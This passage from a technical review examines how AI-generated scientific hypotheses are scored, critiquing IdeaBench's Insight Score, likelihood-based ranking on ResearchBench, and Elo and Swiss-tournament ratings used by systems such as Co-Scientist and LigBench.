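GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a proposal to inject patients with agents that make tumour DNA easier to find in a blood sample. This target idea mentions good results in preclinical models, yet GPT-4o ranked it least feasible, partly because it would need preclinical testing. Guo and colleagues chose these cases as examples of generated ideas doing well on feasibility, so the cases do not show how common such mistakes are.

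### The 2024 results

The table gives the scores for the seven models in the main test, each with five references and with all references. The last row covers a smaller model that Guo and colleagues report only in their appendix.

| Model | Novelty, five references | Novelty, all references | Feasibility, five references | Feasibility, all references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.766 | 0.143 | 0.166 |
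| GPT-4o Mini | 0.446 | 0.528 | 0.159 | 0.207 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.401 | 0.201 | 0.190 | 0.305 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.509 | 0.647 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.430 | 0.568 | 0.242 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.647 | 0.677 | 0.130 | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (appendix only) | 0.709 | 0.795 | 0.048 | 0.069 |

Novelty scores were above 0.5 in ten of the 14 main settings, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.509 is so close to chance that it is weak evidence. GPT-4o had the highest novelty score, in a setting where it judged its own ideas. Feasibility scores never exceeded 0.305, so in every setting the judge ranked at least two-thirds of the generated ideas below the published one. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the models can write ideas at least as novel as published ones, but that the models' ideas are usually less feasible.

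With all the references, GPT-4o had the highest novelty score and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came second on BERTScore, had by far the lowest. The novelty ranking is more believable than the similarity ranking in this respect, but this is only weak evidence for the Insight Score because it only agrees with a general impression of the models.

Guo and colleagues also see a trade-off in which more novel ideas tend to be less feasible. Such a trade-off is plausible in general, but their table supports it only weakly. Across the 14 settings, the correlation between the novelty and feasibility scores is −0.46, and it shrinks to −0.28 without GPT-3.5 Turbo's result for all references. If more novelty meant less feasibility, a longer reading list should have raised one score and lowered the other, but this happened only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both scores rose for four of the other six models, although the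 rise in feasibility was negligible for the largest Llama model. A simpler explanation for the general gap between novelty and feasibility is that somebody has already carried out the published idea.

The results only partly support the further claim that a short, filtered reading list helps less capable models generate novel ideas. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B scored higher with five references, but Llama's difference was only 0.022. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are also the smaller models in their families, clearly scored higher with all the references. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also a special case because long reading lists did not fit into its prompt, so some references were dropped.

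In a separate experiment on papers with at least 15 references, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini anywhere from one reference to the full list. Novelty scores rose with the number of references, while feasibility scores levelled off at a low value. They take this as a sign that the Insight Score is effective, because it reveals a pattern that similarity measures may miss. But they had no independent evidence that the ideas became more novel.

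Another explanation is that a longer list gives a model more material to combine, and the judge rates combinations highly. Guo and colleagues observe that generated ideas that win on novelty often connect concepts or findings from different papers, while the target idea builds on one line of research. Chen and colleagues found that models propose such connections far more often than researchers do, so a judge that treats connection as novelty would reward a common pattern in model output.

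### A high score for partly incoherent text

Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose text was often irrelevant or incoherent, had a novelty score of 0.795 when given all the references, higher than any score in the main test, including GPT-4o's. With five references it scored 0.709, higher than every model in the main test given the same number.

One of its printed answers starts with a reasonable hypothesis about damage to blood vessels after COVID-19, then continues with a stray web address, a date, and a review in which the model calls the hypothesis impressive and lists its strengths. Guo and colleagues explain that such poor text biased the evaluation because language models are not trained on it and their prompts don't account for it. They caution that smaller models cannot reliably produce coherent ideas.

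The judge may have been partly right in a narrow sense, because a jumbled proposal can be unlike anything in the literature. The feasibility scores of 0.048 and 0.069 were the lowest of all, so a reader who looked at both numbers would have had some warning. But the largest Llama model scored only 0.130 and 0.132 for feasibility, and Guo and colleagues kept it in the main results.

Leaving out the small model was reasonable, but people made that decision after reading its answers, and the novelty score would have ranked it first. Incoherent text is the easiest kind of bad idea to notice. A fluent proposal that was empty, or that repeated something well known outside its reading list, could get an equally undeserved novelty score without anyone seeing a reason to remove it.

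### The conference version and later use

In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Guo and colleagues say their metric "aligns with human judgment", but they give no figure for the agreement. In the 2024 version, they support the score with the reading-list experiment and with examples that researchers annotated by hand, but they don't compare GPT-4o's rankings with experts' rankings. Their accompanying code uses the name "Idea Scores" and again generates three ideas per paper.

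The formula seems to have stayed the same, since Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPIE*, cite the conference version but use the 2024 formula. They used it to test their own system, which searches patents for inspiration and then repeatedly combines and alters its best ideas, against four others. GPT-4o Mini wrote the ideas in every system, and GPT-5-mini judged them. Across all the systems, including an early version of their own, novelty scores ranged from 0.716 to 0.926 and feasibility scores from 0.075 to 0.138.

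Five of the six entries in Wang and colleagues' table lie on the Pareto front, meaning that no other system beats any of them on both qualities at once. Wang and colleagues emphasise that both versions of their system are on the front, but so are three of the four rival systems, so the result is little help in choosing a system.

Their novelty scores are much higher than the 0.446 and 0.528 that GPT-4o Mini scored in IdeaBench. The more elaborate systems may have produced better ideas with the same model. But Wang and colleagues also changed the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, which may be more likely to rank generated ideas above published ones. Having GPT-5-mini rank ideas that GPT-4o Mini wrote from a plain prompt would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they did not do this.

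The method is still in use. *AgentPanel* (2026), a study of collaboration between people and AI on scientific questions, reports Insight Scores for novelty and feasibility. *MindFlow* (2026) uses a closely related score, the rate at which generated ideas win pairwise comparisons with expert-written reference ideas. This is the Insight Score's formula with *n* = 1, since the target can then rank only first or second and each paper contributes 0 or 1. *MindFlow* applies it to six qualities, including how timely the problem is and how effective the proposed method is likely to be.

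### One number, two unknowns

The central difficulty with the Insight Score is that it depends on both the quality of the ideas and the accuracy of the judge, and a single number cannot separate them. Suppose that a share *q* of the generated ideas really are more novel than the published idea. The judge recognises this in a share *g* of those cases. When the published idea is really the more novel one, the judge recognises that in a share *t* of cases. The expected score is then

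*S* = *qg* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)

The first term counts the generated ideas that rightly win, and the second counts those that win by mistake. The table shows three invented cases that all give a score of 0.77, about the same as GPT-4o's.

| Generated ideas that are really more novel (*q*) | Judge right when the generated idea is more novel (*g*) | Judge right when the published idea is more novel (*t*) | Insight Score |
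|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 100% | 100% | 0.77 |
| 95% | 80% | 80% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 85% | 25% | 0.77 |

In the first case the judge is perfect and the score is correct. In the second the judge makes the same share of mistakes in both directions, which pulls the score towards 0.5 and makes the ideas look worse than they are. In the last case four-fifths of the generated ideas are less novel than the published ones, but the judge usually prefers them. Adding more papers would not help distinguish the three cases, because it reduces only the random error in *S*.

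*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) suggests that judges sometimes do as badly as in the last case. It tested LLM judges on a fixed set of highly novel human ideas and varied the source of the less novel ones. The judges did better when the less novel ideas were human ideas that critics had faulted for lacking novelty than when one of five language models had written them. With the machine-written ideas, the judges sometimes performed below chance. The same situation arises in the Insight Score whenever a published idea is more novel than the generated ones, and below-chance performance there corresponds to a *t* of less than 50%.

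The study also describes one way this mistake can happen. When a judge relied on its own knowledge, it correctly dismissed certain generated ideas as not novel. When the researchers gave it five related papers, it found that none of them fully covered each idea and called the idea novel. GPT-4o in IdeaBench receives no related papers, so it can't make the mistake in this way. But the example shows that a judge's accuracy can change with the information in the prompt, and that more information does not always help.

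A benchmark that only compares models with each other can tolerate some error. If *g* and *t* are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, a model with better ideas will still have a higher expected score. But the differences may become very small. In the last case of the table, a model with ten percentage points more truly novel ideas would score only 0.01 higher. It is also doubtful that the errors are equal across models, because the judge clearly overrated Llama 3.1 8B's ideas.

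Anyone who knows *g* and *t* can solve the equation for *q*. Measuring *g* and *t* requires ideas whose correct order is already known. Some of those ideas must be machine-written, because a judge that does well on human ideas may do much worse on machine-written ones.

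## Testing whether a judge can pick out the published hypothesis

The same kind of ranking can also test the judge. If the published hypothesis is the best on its list, any rank below first is the judge's mistake. In the equation that separates the quality of the ideas from the accuracy of the judge, this assumption sets *q* to zero, so the judge's accuracy on pairs, *t*, is 1 − *S*, where *S* is the Insight Score.

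If we assume that the published idea is the better one in each pair, GPT-4o's novelty score of 0.766 in IdeaBench means that it recognised the better idea in only 23.4% of pairs, far less often than by guessing. Its feasibility score of 0.166 in the same setting means an accuracy of 83.4%. The assumption is more reasonable if the alternatives have a known flaw.

### How ResearchBench makes wrong alternatives

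*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, ranging from cell biology and physics to business and law. All the papers date from 2024 or later, to limit the chance that they were in a model's training data. The study appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2026.

A language model reads each paper and extracts the research question, a survey of the background and the main hypothesis. It also extracts the paper's "inspirations", usually two or three earlier works whose ideas the researchers combined with the background. For backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, the inspiration would be the chain rule from calculus. Five doctoral students checked the extractions from 62 of the papers, which covered only four of the 12 disciplines. They found major errors in five, including two in the hypothesis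 itself.

A language model wrote 15 alternatives to each published hypothesis, all for the same research question. For ten, the model received only some of the inspirations the researchers had used. For the other five, it received papers that looked like promising inspirations but that the researchers had not used. The alternatives are "wrong" only because the researchers did not propose them. Nobody tested them, and one built from two of three correct inspirations may be close to the published hypothesis.

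The judge reads the question and two hypotheses, and predicts which would be more effective in real experiments. The judge's instructions are to ignore claims about expected performance and give no credit for extra detail. Because many judges favoured whichever hypothesis came first, Liu and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the published hypothesis in 81.6% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V3 in 81.0%. GPT-4o, the judge in IdeaBench, scored 59.6%, and seven of the 11 models scored below 50%. A judge that always chose the first hypothesis would score 50%, so a preference for the first position cannot explain scores below that. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1%, so it must have chosen the alternative in both orders more often than it chose the published hypothesis in both. All 11 models date from 2024, so the scores are a better guide to how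 much judges differ than to how good current ones are.

### Scoring by likelihood

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used 1,323 of these papers to test a method that asks the model for no verdict at all. A language model works by assigning a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Rajwal and colleagues gave a model the background and research question, followed by one of the 16 hypotheses, and recorded the probability of each token in the hypothesis. The score is the average surprise, or negative log-likelihood (NLL):

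NLL(*h*) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*xₜ* | background, question, *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

Here *x*₁ to *x*_T are the tokens of hypothesis *h*. The less likely a token is, the more surprise it adds, and a token with probability 1 adds none. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have surprises of 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Dividing by *T* prevents a hypothesis from scoring worse just because it is long. The model scores each of the 16 hypotheses separately, and the one with the lowest score ranks first.

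Their second score uses the numbers from which the model calculates its probabilities. At each position, the model produces a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The energy score skips softmax and averages the logits of the tokens that actually occur:

*E*(*h*) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ *zₜ*(*xₜ*)

where *zₜ*(*xₜ*) is the logit of token *xₜ*. A low energy again counts as a good fit. Adding 5 to every logit at one position would leave all the probabilities there unchanged but lower the energy at that position by 5. Ordinary training on text corrects only the probabilities, so the overall level of the logits has no fixed meaning, and there is no obvious reason for the energy score to work equally well in every model.

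Both scores require access to a model's logits. Rajwal and colleagues computed the scores for seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters. GPT-5's logits are not available, so they gave it all 16 hypotheses in one prompt and asked for the five most plausible, in order.

### What likelihood found

The main measure is Hit@*k*, the share of papers for which the published hypothesis ranks in the top *k*. With 16 hypotheses, random ordering gives a Hit@1 of 6.25% (1/16) and a Hit@5 of about 31% (5/16). The last column of the table shows how often the published hypothesis ranked above an alternative, averaged over all 15 alternatives.

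| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Pairs won by the published hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 6.25% | 31.3% | 50% |
| NLL, average of seven models | 33.1% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Energy, average of seven models | 32.8% | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| Energy, best model (Llama 3.2 1B) | 53.1% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Energy, worst model (Gemma 2 2B) | 13.5% | 33.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5, asked for its top five | 16.6% | 41.7% | 37.4% (as published) |

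On average, both scores ranked the published hypothesis first about twice as often as GPT-5 did. NLL's Hit@1 was also steady across models, staying between 27.8% and 36.8%.

The best result, 53%, came from the smallest model, but Rajwal and colleagues warn that they picked it out of 14 combinations of model and score after seeing the results. A lucky sample of papers explains little of the result, since the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 56%. The larger problem is that nobody would have known in advance to choose this combination. The same score was close to useless with Gemma 2 2B, which they suspect is because Gemma 2 compresses its largest logits. Anyone applying the method to a new model without an answer key should expect a result closer to 33% than to 53%.

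### Was GPT-5 worse than random?

Rajwal and colleagues describe GPT-5's score of 37.4% of pairs as worse than random ordering. This is misleading because GPT-5 named only five hypotheses, and their calculation treats a published hypothesis outside those five as ranked last.

The published shares show the effect. GPT-5 put the published hypothesis first in 16.6% of papers, second in 6.6%, third in 4.8%, fourth in 5.7% and fifth in 8.0%, and left it out in 58.3%. A hypothesis in place *r* beats 16 − *r* of its 15 competitors, so one in last place beats none:

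0.166 × 15/15 + 0.066 × 14/15 + 0.048 × 13/15 + 0.057 × 12/15 + 0.080 × 11/15 + 0.583 × 0/15 ≈ 0.37

This reproduces the published figure. But GPT-5 did not rate the omitted hypotheses as the worst. The places left for them run from sixth to 16th and average 11th, and a hypothesis in 11th place ranks above five of its 15 competitors. Replacing the final term with 0.583 × 5/15 adds about 0.19 and brings the total to about 57%.

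The 57% is an estimate, since a full ranking could have produced anything from 37% to 76%. Even so, comparing it with 50% was unfair, because a judge that named five hypotheses at random would score only 27% under the published method of counting. Rajwal and colleagues recognise the problem elsewhere and therefore omit another measure, the average of 1/*r*, for GPT-5.

The correction doesn't change GPT-5's Hit@1 or Hit@5, so GPT-5 still did worse than likelihood scoring. It also beat chance only at ranking the published hypothesis first. It ranked that hypothesis second to fifth in 25.1% of cases, compared with 25% for random ordering.

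However, the result comes from one model and one prompt. In the pairwise test by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.6%, higher than any of the NLL scores (68.8% to 74.3%) and almost equal to the best energy score. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used slightly different sets of papers and Claude received the research question without the background survey. Still, it casts doubt on any general claim that likelihood works better than asking a model to choose. Picking five hypotheses out of 16 may be harder than choosing between two.

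GPT-5's performance also varied widely by discipline. It ranked the published hypothesis in its top five for 57.5% of papers in materials science but only 18.5% in earth science, well below the 31% expected from random choice. With more than a hundred papers in each discipline, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. NLL did unusually well in earth science, with a Hit@1 of 42.1%, so the two methods seem to depend on different features of the hypotheses.

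### Clues that have nothing to do with science

A judge can also pick out the published hypothesis by how it is written, without knowing that it is the best one. Rajwal and colleagues say that experts wrote the published hypotheses, which may be more fluent than the alternatives. A language model actually extracted them from the experts' papers, but the concern remains because a model that summarises a finished study will probably write differently from one that invents a proposal.

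One pair that Liu and colleagues print, on how black holes and their galaxies grow, shows such a difference. The published hypothesis is that some galaxies grew faster than their black holes, and it cites the detection of an unusually small black hole as evidence. The alternative describes what "we will quantify" with telescope data. The judge's prompt states that neither hypothesis has been tested. The published one is clearly a report of a result, but GPT-4o still chose the alternative.

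The background survey can also contain clues, because the model extracts it from the same paper as the hypothesis. For a paper on a film that absorbs terahertz radiation, the survey names two mechanisms, guided mode resonance and localised surface plasmon resonance. The published hypothesis attributes the film's absorption to the same two mechanisms. A model that has just processed both terms will assign them a higher probability when they appear again, which lowers the NLL whether or not the hypothesis is any good.

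A simple control would be to score the hypotheses again without the background and question. If the published one still ranked first, its wording alone would be enough to identify it. Rajwal and colleagues report no such control, but an earlier study of likelihood did something similar. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave models two versions of a neuroscience abstract, the original and one with a changed result. The two differed in as few words as possible, for example "increases" instead of "decreases", so writing quality could hardly matter. The model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise.

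The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Their accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues gave them only the sentences containing the changed result, so they had evidently been using the background and methods too. This is good evidence that likelihood can carry scientific information. But the models were predicting the outcome of an experiment, which has a right answer, not judging which of several proposals was most worth trying.

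Memorisation of the published papers is a smaller worry. In Rajwal and colleagues' study, the best results came from two Llama models whose training data ended in December 2023, before any of the papers appeared in a journal. Gemma 4 12B, with data up to January 2025, did no better on NLL than Gemma 2 2B, with data up to April 2024. The older models' training data may still have included preprints, and Rajwal and colleagues do not rule out memorisation. When Liu and colleagues repeated their ranking test using only papers from after July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in April 2024, did about as well as before.

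### Published does not mean best

Even a judge that ignored all these clues could have a good reason to rank another hypothesis above the published one. Publication in a leading journal is evidence that a hypothesis was worth testing, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis was the best of the 16, because the researchers did not choose it from that list. Liu and colleagues examined 100 ranking errors and attributed 11 to pairs in which both hypotheses were reasonable.

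The wording of the task also matters. GPT-5 was asked to find the "most plausible and well-supported" hypotheses, but a leading journal may publish a hypothesis because it turned out to be true when few people expected it. A judge that followed the instruction would rank that hypothesis low, and the benchmark would count this correct answer as an error.

The conflict is sharper for likelihood, because a low NLL means that the model gives the text a high probability. Rajwal and colleagues object that existing judges can favour familiar ideas over novel ones, but their own score does so by definition. *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (Wang, 2024) uses almost the same quantity with the opposite sign, treating a paper as more novel when a language model gives its text a lower probability.

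In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) tested that idea on the abstracts of more than two million papers published after the models' training data ended. Papers that a panel of scientists called surprising averaged a perplexity of 13.20, compared with 9.14 for papers the panel called unsurprising and 9.15 for ordinary research articles. Award-winning conference papers also had higher perplexity than the rest.

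High perplexity doesn't indicate quality either. Retracted research articles averaged 12.09, nearly as high as the surprising papers. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were unusually common in both the most and the least prestigious journals, while in the arts and humanities they were rarer in the most prestigious ones. These results come from finished papers, but if proposals follow the same pattern, a laboratory that kept only the hypotheses with the lowest perplexity would discard many of its most original ideas along with many of its worst.

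## Pairwise contests and the ratings built from them

When a system has written 200 proposals, a judge could hardly compare them all in one prompt. To rank them, developers usually have the judge compare two at a time and then combine its choices into a score for each proposal.

LLM judges also seem to be better at choosing between two papers than at scoring one. To build the ranker for their idea-generating agent, Si and colleagues collected 1,200 papers on language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and converted each into their proposal format. Models were poorly calibrated when they had to predict a paper's review score or the conference's decision. But when they had to pick the accepted paper from a pair of one accepted and one rejected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%.

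One likely reason is that choosing between ideas doesn't require a scale, so a judge that gives almost every idea a 7 may still pick the better of two. The 71.4% may be somewhat inflated, though. The conference announced its decisions in January 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April, so that data may have identified some of the papers as accepted.

### From choices to ratings

The share of contests an idea wins is a poor score if some ideas face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each idea a strength *s*:

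P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

An idea of strength 3 should beat an idea of strength 1 in 75% of contests. A program finds the strengths that make all the observed results most likely, so a win over a strong idea counts for more than a win over a weak one. Chess ratings put the same model on a logarithmic scale, *R* = 400 log₁₀ *s*, which gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

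The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings. The side with a lead of 100 points is expected to win 64% of contests, rising to 76% with a lead of 200 and 91% with a lead of 400. On this scale, GPT-4o's novelty score of 0.766 in IdeaBench corresponds to a lead of about 206 points over the published ideas, and its feasibility score of 0.166 corresponds to a deficit of about 280.

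The Elo system, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo, updates the ratings after every contest:

*R*_new = *R* + *K*(*S* − *E*)

*S* is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), *E* is the win probability from the previous formula, and *K* sets how much ratings can change after each contest. Suppose two ideas both start at 1200 and *K* is 32. The winner rises by 16 to 1216 and the loser falls by 16 to 1184. If one idea leads by 100 points, it gains only 11.5 points if it wins but drops 20.5 if it loses.

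Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, Elo ratings depend on the order of the contests. If the two ideas meet again and the earlier loser wins, it ends at 1201.5 and the earlier winner at 1198.5, even though each has won once. Giving later contests more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but there is no reason to do so for ideas whose text stays the same.

### How many contests

In a round robin, every idea is compared with every other. A Swiss tournament has a fixed number of rounds, and each round pairs ideas with similar records. The table gives the number of judgments each schedule needs.

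| Schedule | 50 ideas | 200 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 1,225 | 19,900 |
| Round robin, both orders | 2,450 | 39,800 |
| Five-round Swiss | 125 | 500 |
| Five-round Swiss, both orders | 250 | 1,000 |

Judging each pair in both orders, as many evaluators do, doubles the number of judgments. A Swiss tournament needs far fewer contests than a round robin, but its results are coarse. After five rounds an idea can have only six scores, from 0 to 5 wins, and about one idea in 32 will have won every contest.

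### Sorting a system's own ideas

Si and colleagues use a Swiss tournament with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge to rank the agent's roughly 200 proposals on each topic. To choose the number of rounds, they ran the tournament on the 1,200 conference papers and compared the average review scores of the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked papers. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many papers would have won every contest so far.

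| Rounds | Top ten | Bottom ten | Gap | Papers with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 5.72 | 0.56 | 600 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 5.24 | 0.90 | 300 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 150 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 4.99 | 0.95 | 75 |
| 5 | 6.42 | 4.69 | 1.73 | 38 |
| 6 | 6.11 | 4.81 | 1.30 | 19 |

They chose five rounds because the gap was widest there. But a sixth round adds information, so the drop from 1.73 to 1.30 is probably due to chance, which easily affects averages of ten papers. Also, even after five rounds, about 38 papers would have tied for first place with perfect records, and some other rule had to pick ten of them.

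The gap widened mainly because the average of the bottom ten fell from 5.72 after one round to 4.81 after six, while the average of the top ten hardly changed. The ranker seems to be better at finding weak papers than at finding the best ones, but the agent needs it to find the best ones.

The study's first author also selected 49 of the agent's proposals by hand. Only 17 of them were among the 49 that the ranker had selected for the blind human study. Two random selections of 49 would have shared about two proposals, so the ranker and the author agreed more than chance would predict. This is only one person's selection, but a large disagreement is not surprising, because a proposal with a 71% chance of winning each contest has only a 19% chance of winning five in a row.

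Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues first described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, uses Elo ratings for the same purpose. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. The ranking agent simulates a scientific debate of several turns between highly rated hypotheses and makes a single quick comparison between lower-rated ones. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritises new and highly rated ones. The system then summarises why hypotheses won or lost and uses the summary to write better ones, so a judge's mistaken preference can affect the next hypotheses as well as the current ranking. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that the system also brings in new knowledge during the tournament.

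Gottweis and colleagues tested the Elo ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. But each question has one right answer, and recognising it may be easier than recognising which untested hypothesis deserves an experiment.

They also found that the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent longer on a research goal. Rising ratings alone are weak evidence of better hypotheses. In a standard Elo system, each contest moves points from the loser to the winner, so the average stays at 1200 whatever the quality of the ideas. The highest rating tends to rise as more hypotheses are added and more contests are held, even if the later hypotheses are no better.

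### Pools without human ideas

A rating describes an idea's chances of winning against the other ideas in its pool, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any predictions.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows how much win rates depend on the pool of ideas being compared. It tests a system that looks for combinations of concepts that fit together but that existing research communities are unlikely to think of. GPT-5.5 judged pairs of ideas based on combinations selected by this system, Claude, Gemini or a random draw. It had to choose the idea that was plausible but less likely to occur to researchers, and it could not declare a tie. The new system won 55.6% of its contests, Gemini 54.4%, Claude 48.9% and the random draw 41.1%. These figures average 50%, as they always do in a balanced tournament, however good or bad the ideas are.

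Artiles and colleagues then reran the tournament with only the better half of each method's ideas. Claude now faced only the other methods' better ideas, and its win rate fell from 48.9% to 27.8% even though its own weaker ideas were gone. The new system's win rate rose to 72.2%.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four idea-generating systems on 100 topics in language processing. The paper's own system, in which several agents debate a proposal, has the highest average Elo rating with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The ratings are useful for choosing among the four systems, but the comparison included no human-written ideas, so all four could produce ideas much better or much worse than a competent researcher's.

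Ratings can show how AI hypotheses compare with human ones only if the pool includes human ideas and there are enough contests between the two groups. When Gottweis and colleagues included the experts' "best guess" answers, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings, but Co-Scientist itself produced those ratings.

### Published ideas as opponents

*Chain of Ideas* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes published ideas in a tournament called Idea Arena, which rates methods instead of single ideas. Ten researchers picked recent AI papers that interested them, and GPT-4o extracted a topic, an idea and an experiment plan from each. Five automated systems, all running on GPT-4o, then wrote ideas on the same 50 topics. The published ideas compete as a sixth method, called Real Paper. GPT-4o compares every pair of methods on each topic in both orders, for a total of 1,500 comparisons.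 It judges novelty, significance, clarity, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and the wins, losses and ties determine each method's Elo rating.

Li and colleagues' own system ranked first among the automated systems. It led the runner-up by 108 points when GPT-4o judged and by 56 points when the ten researchers did. These are modest leads, equivalent to winning 65% and 58% of contests against the runner-up. GPT-4o and the researchers also disagreed about which system came second.

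Overall, the winning system was about level with Real Paper. It was ahead on novelty and significance but well behind on clarity, feasibility and expected effectiveness, much as in IdeaBench. The overall result therefore depends on weighting the five qualities equally, and a laboratory with a small budget might give feasibility more weight. The human judges did not see which method had produced each idea, but they may have recognised some of the published ones because they had chosen the papers themselves.

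Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, criticise Idea Arena for comparing only generated ideas with each other. They overlook Real Paper, but their benchmark does use far more human work, with 11,164 papers from three machine-learning conferences, more than a third of them rejected. It converts reviewers' scores for overall rating, contribution and soundness to a scale from 0 to 5.

An LLM rewrites each new idea in a standard four-part form, gives it a starting score, and compares it with similar papers one at a time. An Elo update changes the idea's score after each contest, while the paper keeps the score its reviewers gave it. The Elo formula uses a scale of 1.5 instead of the usual 400, so an idea that leads by one point has an expected win rate of 82%. The step size, *K*, starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 5% after every contest. Because the papers' scores are fixed, a new idea's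 score can be compared with them as well as with the scores of other new ideas. An idea rated 2.8 should do about as well as the average paper in the collection.

The method's accuracy depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested several models on 269 pairs of similar papers. GPT-5 identified the paper with the higher overall rating 82.0% of the time, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o. They argue that GPT-5's mistakes do little damage because most involve papers with nearly equal scores, where the updates are small. But by their own formula, a contest between equals moves the score by half of *K*, or 0.25 at the start, which is about half the difference they found between accepted and rejected papers. The convergence they emphasise doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because the steps keep shrinking and a score would settle even if the judge chose at random.

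Their results raise a larger doubt about whether the ratings reflect the quality of ideas. In a test on 50 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, the accepted papers had an average overall rating of 2.547, below the collection's average of 2.825, even though the collection includes thousands of rejected papers. Ideas by GPT-5.2 averaged 3.974. According to the formula, an idea with that rating should beat a typical accepted paper about 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 may have better ideas than most researchers at a leading conference, or the judge may favour something about the way it presents them.

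LigBench does not use contests to judge novelty. Wang and colleagues reason that comparing an idea with one paper is not enough, because novelty depends on the existing literature as a whole. Instead, LigBench bases 70% of the novelty score on the idea's similarity to papers found in a search and 30% on the LLM's initial estimate. The similarity part combines the similarity of the closest paper (weight 0.6) with the average across all the papers found (weight 0.4), and a curve converts the result to a score from 0 to 5. For example, if the closest paper has a similarity of 0.85 and the average is 0.65, the combined similarity is 0.77 and the curve gives a score of about 1.8. If the LLM's estimate was 4, the final novelty score is about 2.4.

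On this measure, GPT-5.2's large lead disappears. Its ideas average 2.583 for novelty, slightly below the accepted papers' 2.627. The combined score correlated at 0.724 with human judgments of novelty, compared with 0.698 for similarity alone and 0.651 for the LLM alone, so including similarity helps. But including it also means that a jumbled proposal that resembles nothing in the literature would score well.

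### Ties and circular preferences

Some judges have to pick a winner, while others can declare a tie. How the evaluator counts ties can change the result considerably. Suppose a system wins 40 of 100 contests, loses 20 and ties 40. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 60%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points. If ties are left out, the win rate is 67% and the lead is about 120 points. If only outright wins count, the win rate is 40% and the system seems to be losing.

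Ties also account for much of the disagreement between judges. Ma and colleagues had two researchers rank proposals on ten topics and compared their preferences with those of the LLM judges. The researchers and the LLMs gave the same verdict in only about 64% of cases, but they preferred opposite proposals in no more than 10%. In most of the remaining cases, only one side declared a tie. Ruling out ties would remove this kind of disagreement, but many of the forced choices would probably be close to random.

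Circular preferences are a more basic problem because a single rating for each idea cannot represent them. A judge might prefer A to B for its originality, B to C for its practicality, and C to A for its importance. Suppose it makes each of these choices 75% of the time. In a full round robin, all three ideas would receive equal ratings. If A and C never met, A would be rated 191 points above B, and B 191 points above C. The resulting 382-point gap implies that A would beat C 90% of the time, although the judge would choose C over A 75% of the time. If A and B were the pair that never met, B would come first and A last.

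Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2025), in *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system*, prove the general result that Elo ratings depend on who plays whom when preferences can be circular. Any fixed pattern of pairings has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected, but a different pattern can give a different set. This matters for Swiss tournaments and Co-Scientist, which both leave out most pairs and choose the rest partly by rating or similarity.

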